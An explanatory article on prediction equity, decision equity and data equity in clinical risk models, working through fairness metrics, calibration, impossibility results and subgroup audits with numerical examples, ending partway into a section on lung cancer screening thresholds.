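# Prediction equity, decision equity and data equity in clinical risk models

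## What do prediction equity, decision equity and data equity mean?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. Some models use only a few facts, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and can be calculated by hand. Others use hundreds of thousands of entries in an electronic health record, including the free text of doctors' notes. Doctors and hospitals use the estimates to choose whom to screen, refer, treat or watch more closely. Much of that care is in short supply, so patients can miss out on it if a model works badly for them.

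Researchers therefore compare how models work for different groups, meaning patients who share an attribute such as race, sex, age or deprivation. A model has prediction equity if it predicts equally well for each group, by some stated measure. Decision equity means that no group fares worse than another because of the decisions people make using the predictions. Data equity means that each group is represented, measured and recorded equally well in the data used to build and test the model. A failure of one often causes a failure of another, but not always, so a hospital that has checked only one can't assume it knows about the other two.

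### One patient, from record to outcome

Ana, an invented patient, is 54 and lives on the south side of a town whose clinic tries to prevent type 2 diabetes. The clinic's model uses her age, weight, family history and past blood sugar results to estimate that she has a 17% risk of developing diabetes within ten years. The clinic offers a place on a diet and exercise programme to everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or above. That 20% is the threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the clinic recommends an action. Ana's risk is below the threshold, so she gets no offer, and she has diabetes by the age of 61.

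Five steps connect Ana's record to her illness: recorded data, predicted risk, recommendation, action and health outcome. Something could have gone wrong at several of them. Perhaps another hospital found high blood sugar two years earlier, and the model would have put Ana's risk at 23% if that result had reached the clinic. Perhaps her record was complete, but the developers fitted the model mostly to people unlike her, so it understates risk for women like her. Or perhaps the model predicted 23% and the clinic offered her the programme, but it met on weekday mornings, when she works.

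Equity concerns differences between groups, so a single lost test result does not show inequity. Data equity fails if test results go missing more often for people on the south side than for people on the north side. Prediction equity fails if the model's estimates are worse for people on the south side. Decision equity covers what happens after the prediction: who gets an offer, who can take it up, and who ends up healthier. People disagree about how many of these later steps to examine before calling the decisions equitable.

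### Measuring how well a model predicts

Suppose the clinic had followed 1,000 patients for ten years before starting the programme. Of these, 200 developed diabetes, so the base rate (the share of a group that has or develops the condition) was 20%. The model had "flagged" 320 of the 1,000, meaning it put their risk at or above the threshold. Each patient falls into one of four cells.

| | Developed diabetes | Did not | Total |
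|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (20% or above) | 160 true positives | 160 false positives | 320 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 160 of 800, or 20%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 160 of 320, or 50%. Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 160 flagged patients who have the outcome, but different denominators, which matters a good deal when groups have different base rates. If the clinic acts on every flag, its decision rate, the share of patients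 it recommends for the programme, is 320 of 1,000, or 32%.

All of these figures change with the threshold. Two other common measures use the predicted risks directly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If the model predicts a 30% risk for each of 50 patients, about 15 should develop diabetes. If 25 do, the model underestimates their risk. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. For example, if two patients who developed diabetes had scores of 40% and 15%, and three who did not had scores of 30%, 15% and 10%, there are six pairs to compare. The patient with diabetes has the higher score in four pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

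A model's calibration can change without affecting how it ranks patients. If every predicted risk were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same and the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but a patient whose predicted risk was 30% would now be at 15% and would no longer get an offer. If only the south-side patients' risks were halved, the AUROC within each side of town would still be unchanged.

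### Equal performance, equal allocation, equal outcomes

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) is the closest precedent for the split between prediction and decision equity. The paper, written by physicians and computer scientists, most of them at Google, proposes three principles from distributive justice, the part of ethics that deals with who should get what. It focuses on "protected groups", populations that have faced human and structural bias in the past.

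Equal performance requires a model to be equally accurate for protected and other patients. Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and Rajkomar and colleagues choose the measure according to which error causes harm. When a missed patient loses the chance of treatment, they favour equal sensitivity, which computer scientists call equal opportunity. When a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, equal specificity matters more. If one group's alerts are wrong more often, clinicians may learn to ignore them, which is a reason to want equal positive predictive value. Equal sensitivity and equal specificity together are called equalized odds. A model generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria when base rates differ between groups, so a claim of prediction equity is incomplete without the measure used.

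Equal allocation requires a model to flag the same share of patients for a resource in each group, whether or not the flags are correct, though one may first adjust for relevant differences such as other illnesses. It is most appealing when the records reflect past bias. For example, if doctors used to refer too few women for a procedure, a model that accurately predicts those referrals will also flag too few women.

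Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal patient outcomes the most important principle. Its weak form, equal benefit, requires that both groups gain similarly from the model. Its strong form, equalized outcomes, requires that both gain and that the gap between them narrows. Suppose a programme cuts diabetes from 20% to 15% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another. The rate has fallen by five points in each group, which is equal benefit, but the gap is still ten points. If the rates had instead fallen to 12% and 7%, the gap would have halved, and the programme would have moved towards equalized outcomes.

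A developer can check a model's performance and allocation before it is used, but not its effect on outcomes. The paper cautions against treating equal performance as a stand-in for equal outcomes. The treatment may work less well in one group, making outcomes unequal even when the model is equally accurate across groups. Clinicians may also make up for a poor model with extra vigilance, so outcomes can be equal even when accuracy is not.

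Equal performance is the same as prediction equity, and equal allocation and equal outcomes are two interpretations of decision equity. This scheme has no separate principle for data equity. The paper's glossary of biases includes problems with data, such as "minority bias" (too few patients from a group for the model to learn from) and "missing data bias", but treats them as causes of downstream unfairness. Later writers have made data quality a goal in itself.

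### What counts as data equity

In *Building fairer data systems*, a World Economic Forum article, Stonier, Woodman and Yee Amezaga acknowledge that data equity has no globally agreed definition. The Forum's own definition is hard to object to, but it describes something hard to measure. It begins with "the shared responsibility for fair data practices" and goes on to human rights, dignity and access to economic and cultural resources.

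*Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) gives a more usable definition. Data equity aims at fair and inclusive representation, collection and use of data, so that systematic bias does not lead to invalid conclusions and decisions. The paper builds this definition from ten concepts, half from computer science (such as transparency and privacy) and half from public health (such as representativeness and information bias, which is error in measuring or recording the variables that matter). One of the ten is fairness, measured with equalized odds and similar criteria, so data equity in this sense includes much of prediction equity. An earlier four-part scheme by Jagadish and colleagues (2021), which Wang and colleagues summarise, instead extends data equity to "outcome equity", which concerns the effects of deployed systems on the people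 they affect.

The narrower definition of data equity covers only how well a dataset represents, measures and records each group. Including predictions and decisions in the definition would not help us find out whether good data lead to good predictions and fair decisions. A dataset represents a group well if it holds enough of the group's patients, and the right ones. It measures them well if instruments and questionnaires are as accurate for them as for anyone else. It records them well if their results and diagnoses reach the file, which Ana's blood sugar did not. If a patient's disease was never diagnosed, the data show the patient as healthy. An outcome recorded wrongly in this way is called a label error.

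Representation looks the easiest of the three to measure. The participation-to-prevalence ratio divides a group's share of the study by its share of the wider population. If the south side has 20% of the town's patients and 10% of those in the dataset, the ratio is 0.5, and researchers often take 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate. But the ratio can mislead. A group that makes up 2% of both the town and a dataset of 5,000 patients has a ratio of 1.0 with only 100 people in the data. At a base rate of 20%, about 20 of them have the disease, which is very little for a model to learn from. Wang and colleagues accept that neither sample size nor representation alone may determine how much data is needed for equal predictability.

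They also end by warning that data equity is a necessary first step but guarantees neither "learning" equity, by which they mean roughly prediction equity, nor decision equity. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2026) kept the warning in a later version of the work, published in *JAMA Health Forum*. Their idea of decision equity is broad and includes whether people and communities have the information and power to make choices about their own health, with or without a model.

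### The same ideas under other names

Terminology varies between papers. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) distinguish "model fairness", meaning similar performance for different patient groups, from "outcome fairness", which concerns health disparities among the patients a hospital uses the model on. They argue that better performance for a group will probably improve its health, but that fair outcomes don't prove the model is fair, because the way a hospital uses it may compensate for its faults.

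*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, uses another set of three terms: algorithmic fairness, procedural equity and distributive equity. Algorithmic fairness is again prediction equity. Distributive equity refers to which departments and populations have access to the systems, not how the systems distribute care. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses only two of the older categories, equal allocation and equal performance.

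Papers define even the technical terms differently. Hoche and colleagues define equalized odds as having the same AUROC in each group, while Rajkomar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues define it as having the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group. These definitions are not equivalent, because halving one group's scores does not change its AUROC but can sharply lower its sensitivity at a fixed threshold.

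Some notions of fairness do not compare group averages. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of machine learning for health, covers group, individual and causal frameworks. Individual fairness requires that similar patients get similar treatment. Counterfactual fairness, a well-known causal notion, requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same had the patient been of another race or sex. Prediction, decision and data equity are all group notions, so a clinic could satisfy all three and still treat two similar patients differently.

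### Three readings of decision equity

"No group fares worse" leaves open what faring worse consists in. On the simplest reading, decision equity means equal decision rates. Write D = 1 for a patient who gets the offer and A for the patient's group. Then the requirement is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1) for every group a,

which is equal allocation again, or in the language of computer science, demographic parity. As Wang and colleagues point out, it rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. If 20% of one group and 10% of another will develop diabetes, a model that flags exactly those people breaks the rule.

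A second reading asks for equal decision rates at equal need. If Y = 1 marks a patient who needs the programme and Y = 0 one who does not, then

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and both values of y.

This has the form of equalized odds, where prediction equity and decision equity overlap. If need means having the outcome, and the clinic acts on every flag, then equal sensitivity is a property of both the model and the decisions. The two kinds of equity differ when the clinic overrides some flags or has fewer places than flags, or when need means something other than the outcome in the data, such as being able to benefit from treatment.

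The remaining reading is equal benefit, which means the decisions should help each group equally. An early version for prediction models appears in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which sets the goal of a policy that maximises total utility while keeping the distribution of utility independent of a sensitive attribute such as race. The paper acknowledges that this greatly simplifies clinical decisions because it leaves out patients' preferences, limited capacity and treatments that work better in some people than in others. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) applies a similar idea using net benefit, which credits a model for true positives and penalises it for false positives.

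Equal decision rates across groups don't guarantee equal decision rates among patients with equal need. Suppose the north and south of a town each have 1,000 patients and 100 places, with 200 patients in need in the north and 100 in the south. Both sides have places for 10% of their patients, but the north has enough for only half of its patients in need, while the south has enough for all of them.

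Benefit also depends on how often the programme works. Suppose it prevents diabetes in 30% of the northern patients in need who get a place, but in only 20% of the southern ones, because more of them work on weekday mornings. Suppose too that the model is perfect, so every place goes to someone in need and prediction errors cause no differences between the regions. If the north keeps its 100 places, how many should the south get?

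| Reading | Places, north / south | Decision rate, north / south | Share of those in need with a place, north / south | Cases prevented per 100 in need, north / south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal decision rates | 100 / 100 | 10% / 10% | 50% / 100% | 15 / 20 |
| Equal rates at equal need | 100 / 50 | 10% / 5% | 50% / 50% | 15 / 10 |
| Equal benefit | 100 / 75 | 10% / 7.5% | 50% / 75% | 15 / 15 |

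The south should get 100, 50 or 75 places, depending on the reading. Improving the model could not settle which number is right, because the model is already perfect. "Equal benefit" can also be measured in two ways: per person in need, as in the table, or per resident. The clinic prevents 30 cases among 1,000 residents in the north but, even in the bottom row, only 15 among 1,000 in the south. To match the north per resident, the south would need 150 places, but only 100 people there are in need.

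### Why health equity is not identical treatment

Health equity underlies all of this and is broader than anything a model can deliver. *So what?*, a paper on how to put proven health programmes into practice, describes equity as every part of the population having a fair and just opportunity to be healthy. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* sets a higher standard, based on results rather than opportunity, in which everyone attains their full potential for health. In its example, two people born with different health needs end up equally healthy. Both definitions allow unequal treatment, and the example almost requires it, because people with different needs who get the same care will usually differ in health afterwards. In Ana's town, an evening class for people who work in the mornings would be unequal treatment of this kind.

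*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* concludes that strict equality may suit other fields but is inadequate for models meant to promote health equity. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, go further and defend "affirmative algorithms", which perform better for traditionally disadvantaged patients than for others. They accept that the decisions of such algorithms may be unfair by the standard measures, but argue that the fairness of algorithmic decisions is the wrong thing to judge. Hoche and colleagues are more wary, and hold that differences in performance deserve ethical scrutiny even when they favour an unprivileged group. The two positions are closer than they look, because calling for scrutiny does not rule out affirmative algorithms, and Hoche and colleagues do not think every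 difference is unfair. When a condition is harder to predict in some patients for biological reasons, they would document the difference and restrict the model's use if necessary.

How to address the differences that need correcting depends on the aim. Hoche and colleagues describe an egalitarian principle, which minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, and a "maximin" principle, which does the most for the worst-off group. Suppose a clinic has two models to choose from. The first has a sensitivity of 85% in the north of town and 72% in the south, and the second has 70% and 68%. Under the egalitarian principle, the clinic would choose the second model because its gap is only two points, although it misses more patients in both areas. Under maximin, it would choose the first because sensitivity in the south is higher, despite the thirteen-point gap.

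## How can a model be accurate overall and wrong for one group?

The clinic choosing between two models knew how sensitive each was in the north and the south of town, but many evaluations don't report results by group. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that researchers typically report performance for a whole dataset, such as a single AUROC or calibration plot. A single figure mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose 900 people in the north and 100 in the south develop diabetes, and a model flags 85% of them in the north but only 45% in the south. Its overall sensitivity is 81%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the model misses most of the southern cases.

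Collins and colleagues give the example of the Framingham risk score for heart disease, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence once recommended. An independent test found that it overestimated risk in men of all ages. Collins and colleagues want researchers to look for and report groups for whom a model predicts poorly, because poor predictions can lead to harmful decisions.

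### Errors that cancel out

A model can be perfectly calibrated for a population while being wrong for everyone in it. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, in which the model gives each patient a risk of either 80% or 20%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | True risk | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 men | 40% | 4 |
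| 80% | 40 women | 90% | 36 |
| 20% | 40 men | 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 10 women | 60% | 6 |

Of the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 80%, 40 (80%) have the condition, as do 10 (20%) of the 50 with a predicted risk of 20%. The predictions match these overall rates because the model overestimates every man's risk and underestimates every woman's, and these errors cancel out within each group of 50.

Suppose doctors use a model to decide which of 100 patients to treat, and they treat everyone whose predicted risk is 50% or above. This threshold makes sense if treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good, because treating a group is then worthwhile only if more than half of its members are sick. The doctors treat ten men, only four of whom have the condition, and don't treat ten women, six of whom have it. Treating none of the men and all of the women would help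 both groups more than following the model does. Across all 100 patients, however, using the model is better than treating everyone or no one.

Checking calibration separately by sex reveals the problem. The average predicted risk is 32% for men, of whom 16% have the condition, and 68% for women, of whom 84% have it. Comparing AUROCs would not reveal this, because the AUROC is 0.68 for both sexes. The AUROC for everyone together is higher, at 0.80, because many of the pairs it compares consist of a sick woman and a healthy man, and women tend to have both higher scores and higher risk.

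Hoessly's example is extreme, and shows what can happen but not how often. The error is easy to fix, because a model that took sex into account could give every patient in the table the correct risk. The doctors would then treat all of the women and none of the men, and whether that is fair is a separate question.

### Higher accuracy with lower sensitivity

Some measures can make a model look better for the group whose cases it misses more often. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, studied 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. They trained two neural networks to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient, using information available on arrival, such as age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and urgency. Only one network also used race. To separate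 the effect of race from chance, the researchers started the networks from matching weights, trained them on the same batches of data and repeated the process 50 times.

Adding race hardly changed the overall results, but the results for each group changed much more. Overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, was 76.75% for both networks, and the AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.839.

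| Group | Share admitted | Sensitivity, without / with race | Accuracy, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 64.7% / 65.4% | 75.0% / 74.8% |
| Black | 28.4% | 53.5% / 43.2% | 78.6% / 78.8% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 48.9% / 38.9% | 79.6% / 80.4% |
| Asian | 31.1% | 58.0% / 54.5% | 80.0% / 79.7% |
| Other | 30.2% | 58.4% / 55.2% | 80.7% / 80.6% |

Sensitivity fell by about ten points for Black and Hispanic patients, yet accuracy for both groups rose slightly. With race included, the network was more accurate for Hispanic patients than for White patients, although it caught only 39% of Hispanic admissions and 65% of White ones. This is possible because accuracy mixes two kinds of correct answer in proportions that depend on the base rate p:

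accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

Three-quarters of the Hispanic patients went home, so specificity counts three times as much as sensitivity in their accuracy. A model that never predicted admission would miss every admission in both groups, yet it would be 75% accurate for Hispanic patients and 57% accurate for White patients.

A model's accuracy for a group can rise while its sensitivity falls. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the validation data, adding race made the network miss about 735 more admissions but raise about 774 fewer false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it improved slightly.

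The hospital admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often, and the network that used race as an input learned this pattern. It lowered their predicted probabilities, by an average of 3.1% for Black patients and 5.0% for Hispanic patients, which put some of these patients below the cut-off. When Licoppe and colleagues made the groups the same size and then shuffled the race labels, the average shifts nearly disappeared. Both networks were fairly well calibrated in every group, so a calibration check would not have revealed the gap in sensitivity, although it would have caught the error in Hoessly's example.

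Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could lead to missed or delayed admissions. This is plausible, but the study does not show it directly, because the networks predicted what the hospital decided rather than what patients needed. If doctors had sent home Black patients who needed a bed, those discharges would count as correct in the data. The study also covers only one hospital, and a large part of the gap was present even without race as an input, when sensitivity was 16 points lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

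### A sepsis model whose performance followed the base rate

Researchers sometimes find differences between groups and conclude that the model is not treating any group unusually. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model is made by Epic Systems, a health record software company, and hospitals were using it at 731 sites by August 2025. The test covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and included a fairness audit that compared the AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

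The model's performance was closely associated with each group's sepsis rate. Wong and colleagues found no major departures from this pattern that would suggest age, sex, race or ethnicity in itself affected performance. Sepsis rates were higher in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, for example, 2.3% of White patients' encounters met the criteria for sepsis, compared with 1.3% of Black patients'.

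The base rate alone cannot explain a difference in AUROC. The AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so doubling the number with sepsis would leave it unchanged if the new cases were like the old ones. Something that varies with the base rate must be responsible, possibly how complex the patients are or when their sepsis begins. For whole hospitals, the AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth, where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, but 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, where the rates were 5.9% and 7.1%. Wong and colleagues point out that the Michigan and Oregon sites are specialist centres with more complex patients. Sepsis there also more often begins after admission, which makes it harder to predict.

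If similar differences explain the results for groups of patients, the model may have no particular fault to correct. But patients in a group with a lower AUROC still get less reliable predictions. The audit can therefore help explain why prediction equity fails, but it cannot show that prediction equity holds.

### Why every measure can't be equal

Even good developers can't avoid some differences between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this with an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR), the positive predictive value (PPV), the base rate p, and the false negative rate (FNR), which is 100% minus sensitivity.

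Take a group of N patients. Of these, pN have the condition, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the true positives. If the PPV is 50%, there is one false positive for every true positive, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV of them. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N patients without the condition gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

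If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, except in the unusual case where the model correctly flags no one or raises no false alarms.

The diabetes clinic had a base rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 50%, which gave a false positive rate of 20%. Suppose a second clinic also has 1,000 patients, but a base rate of 10%. With the same sensitivity and PPV, it flags 80 people who develop diabetes and 80 of the 900 who do not, so its false positive rate is 8.9%. The clinics could instead equalize a different pair of measures from sensitivity, PPV and false positive rate, but then the third would differ.

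| Measures kept equal | Sensitivity, 10% / 20% base rate | PPV, 10% / 20% base rate | False positive rate, 10% / 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and PPV | 80% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 8.9% / 20% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 31% / 50% | 20% / 20% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 80% / 36% | 50% / 50% | 8.9% / 8.9% |

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had called it biased because its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that the PPV was the same for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal PPVs could not also have equal error rates.

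The same trade-off appears in the admissions study. Its published figures imply that, without race in the model, the PPV was 74% for White patients, 65% for Black patients and 62% for Hispanic patients. With race, it was 74%, 71% and 69%. Adding race therefore brought the groups' PPVs closer together but pushed their sensitivities further apart, so whether it improved prediction equity depends on which of the two is used to measure it.

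Chouldechova's equation applies once a threshold has divided patients into flagged and unflagged. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients with the condition have the same average score in each group.
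- Patients without the condition have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of patients with the condition and y the average score of patients without it, and suppose that both are the same in every group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Its average score is also a weighted average of x and y, so

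p = p × x + (1 − p) × y.

If x is not 1, this rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the base rate must be too. If x is 1, then y must be 0, so every patient with the condition has a score of 100% and every patient without it has a score of 0%.

For example, suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another have a condition, the risk scores are calibrated in both groups, and patients with the condition have an average score of 50% in each. Patients without the condition must then have an average score of 5.6% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. The difference in base rates makes their average score more than twice as high in the second group, even if nobody has made a mistake.

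The two exceptions don't offer much help. Perfect prediction is impossible for most medical conditions. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it, and one way to meet them is to give every patient the same score, which is useless for deciding whom to treat. Aiming for approximate equality isn't enough either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. The results also apply to doctors' risk estimates.

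A hospital still can't dismiss every difference as mathematically necessary. The model in Hoessly's example was miscalibrated for both sexes, and adding one piece of information would have corrected this. The theorems also don't determine which measures a hospital should equalize when it can't equalize them all, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

### Choosing among 62 metrics

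In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Only 18 were designed for healthcare. Only one, the subgroup net benefit, measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model are likely to do more good than harm. Thirty-three of the 62 depend on a threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason.

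Matos and colleagues would first ask whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted. For a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy, the biopsy result is a reliable record of who has cancer, so it makes sense to compare how well the model predicts that result in each group. If the records instead reflect unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues suggest metrics that ignore the recorded outcome, such as comparing decision rates among patients with similar illnesses.

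When the outcomes are reliable, they recommend comparing AUROCs, but only together with calibration, with a calibration plot for each group. Hoessly's example, in which men and women have identical AUROCs, shows why AUROC alone is not enough. They would report sensitivity only with specificity, and PPV only with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition). Even then, the results hold only for the threshold used. Clinical utility metrics are the only threshold-based metrics they would report alone, though they want more testing of subgroup net benefit.

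They advise against comparing overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. In the admissions study, this comparison would suggest that the network worked better for Hispanic patients than for White patients. They also advise against equalized odds, one of the best-known criteria. They object to combining sensitivity and the false positive rate into one figure, because that makes it hard to tell which kind of error differs between groups. They don't object to reporting the two side by side, so their disagreement with researchers who favour equalized odds is partly about presentation.

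Matos and colleagues also question whether equal performance across groups should be the goal. AUROCs of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another differ by as much as 0.70 and 0.60, but the consequences for patients may be very different. They would rather require a minimum acceptable performance for every group, based on clinical relevance and known health disparities. This avoids making a model worse for one group just to close a gap. It also allows large differences above the minimum, and they accept that it may still be a problem if one group benefits less. Models often deteriorate as patients and care change, and performance may decline first for the groups that benefited least at the start.

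### Small groups and overlapping attributes

A hospital needs enough patients to estimate whichever measure it chooses. Suppose a model flags 16 of the 20 people with the disease in a minority group of 100. Its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the model could be much worse for this group than for others, or better. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 people with the disease, or 1,250 patients at the same base rate. If only 2% of the group had the disease, the hospital would need about 12,500 patients. Matos and colleagues found that most fairness metrics are reported without confidence intervals, so a reader may not be able to tell a real difference from chance.

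Researchers often merge small groups to get larger samples, but this can hide the differences they are looking for. The Boston hospital's records had 33 different entries for race and ethnicity, which Licoppe and colleagues reduced to five groups. They acknowledge that the "Other" group is too varied to interpret easily.

Checking one attribute at a time has a similar weakness. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 20%. The true risk is 30% for younger men and older women, and 10% for older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, the average true risk is 20% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. The model passes a calibration check by sex and another by age, but is wrong by 10 percentage points for every patient.

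Checking a model's accuracy for every combination of patient characteristics is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and five levels of deprivation make 200 groups. A dataset of 5,000 patients would have an average of 25 people in each group, and only five of them would have the disease at a base rate of 20%. If a researcher tested all 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about ten would appear to have a problem by chance.

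Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, instead use an algorithm to search for the groups. It orders patients by each characteristic, such as age, and compares how the predicted risks and the actual outcomes are distributed along it. If the distributions differ by more than chance would explain, it splits the patients in two at the point of greatest difference and repeats the search within each part. In simulations with 1,000 patients, the method found a difference about 5% of the time when none existed and 94% of the time when there was severe miscalibration. It was much less reliable at finding small errors.

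Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a large trial in the early 1990s. All six performed similarly overall, with AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good calibration. Yet the search found groups whose risk was overestimated or underestimated, most of them defined by three or more characteristics. One model substantially underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and waited longer for relief after treatment. A standard audit by race, sex and age would not have tested this group separately. The patterns largely held up in patients left out of the search, but estimates for very small groups were less stable, and Neher and Wolfson suggest a minimum of about 50 patients per group. They regard the results as leads for further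 investigation, not as proof of unfairness.

Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group will die without treatment, and doctors respond with treatment that reduces deaths to 15%. The model now appears to have overestimated the group's risk by a factor of two, and lowering its predictions to match could deprive later patients of the treatment. Neher and Wolfson deal with this by estimating how many patients would have died if all of them had received streptokinase, one of the two clot-dissolving drugs they compared. This works best in a randomised trial. With ordinary hospital records, the estimates can be wrong because doctors may have chosen the treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down.

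## Why does one threshold give equally well predicted groups different decisions, and is that unfair?

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated and equally accurate in two groups, doctors who apply one threshold to everyone can treat four times as many patients in one group as in the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, each with either a 20% or an 80% risk of having a disease. The model predicts every patient's risk correctly. In group A, 800 patients are at 20% and 200 are at 80%. In group B, the numbers are reversed. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is 50% or above.

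| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% / at 80% | 800 / 200 | 200 / 800 |
| Patients with the disease | 160 + 160 = 320 | 40 + 640 = 680 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Decision rate | 20% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 160 / 320 = 50% | 640 / 680 = 94% |
| False positive rate | 40 / 680 = 6% | 160 / 320 = 50% |

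The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0. For patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the gap is 0.8 for the fifth who have the disease and 0.2 for the rest, so the squared gaps average 0.16. The average is also 0.16 for patients at 80%, so both groups have the same Brier score even though they mix these patients in different proportions. The AUROC is also the same. If each patient with the disease is paired with each patient without it, the one with the disease has the higher predicted risk in 47% of pairs and the same predicted risk in 50%, in both groups.

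The model misses half of group A's cases because they occur among its 800 low-risk patients, whereas only 40 of group B's 680 cases occur among low-risk patients. Yet the doctors follow the same rule for both groups, treating patients at 80% risk but not those at 20%.

The reason is that calibration and decision rates depend on different things. Write R for the predicted risk and t for the threshold. Calibration concerns what happens to patients who have a given score:

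P(Y = 1 | R = r, group) = r.

The decision rate concerns how many patients have a high enough score:

decision rate = P(R ≥ t | group).

The first equation does not constrain the second, so two calibrated groups have equal decision rates only if the same share of each lies at or above the threshold. Equal base rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If a third group had 800 patients at 10% and 200 at 60%, its base rate would be 20% rather than group A's 32%, but doctors would treat 20% of both groups. If group A's records lacked the details that distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones, a calibrated model could give all 1,000 patients a risk of 32%, and doctors would treat none of them even though the base rate was unchanged.

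### Lung cancer screening at a 2% threshold

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in lung cancer screening. A low-dose CT scan can find a tumour early, but it also produces false alarms, some of which lead to painful biopsies or surgery. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening guidelines, therefore recommends yearly scans only for people at high risk, defined as those aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (a pack a day for 20 years, or the equivalent) and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

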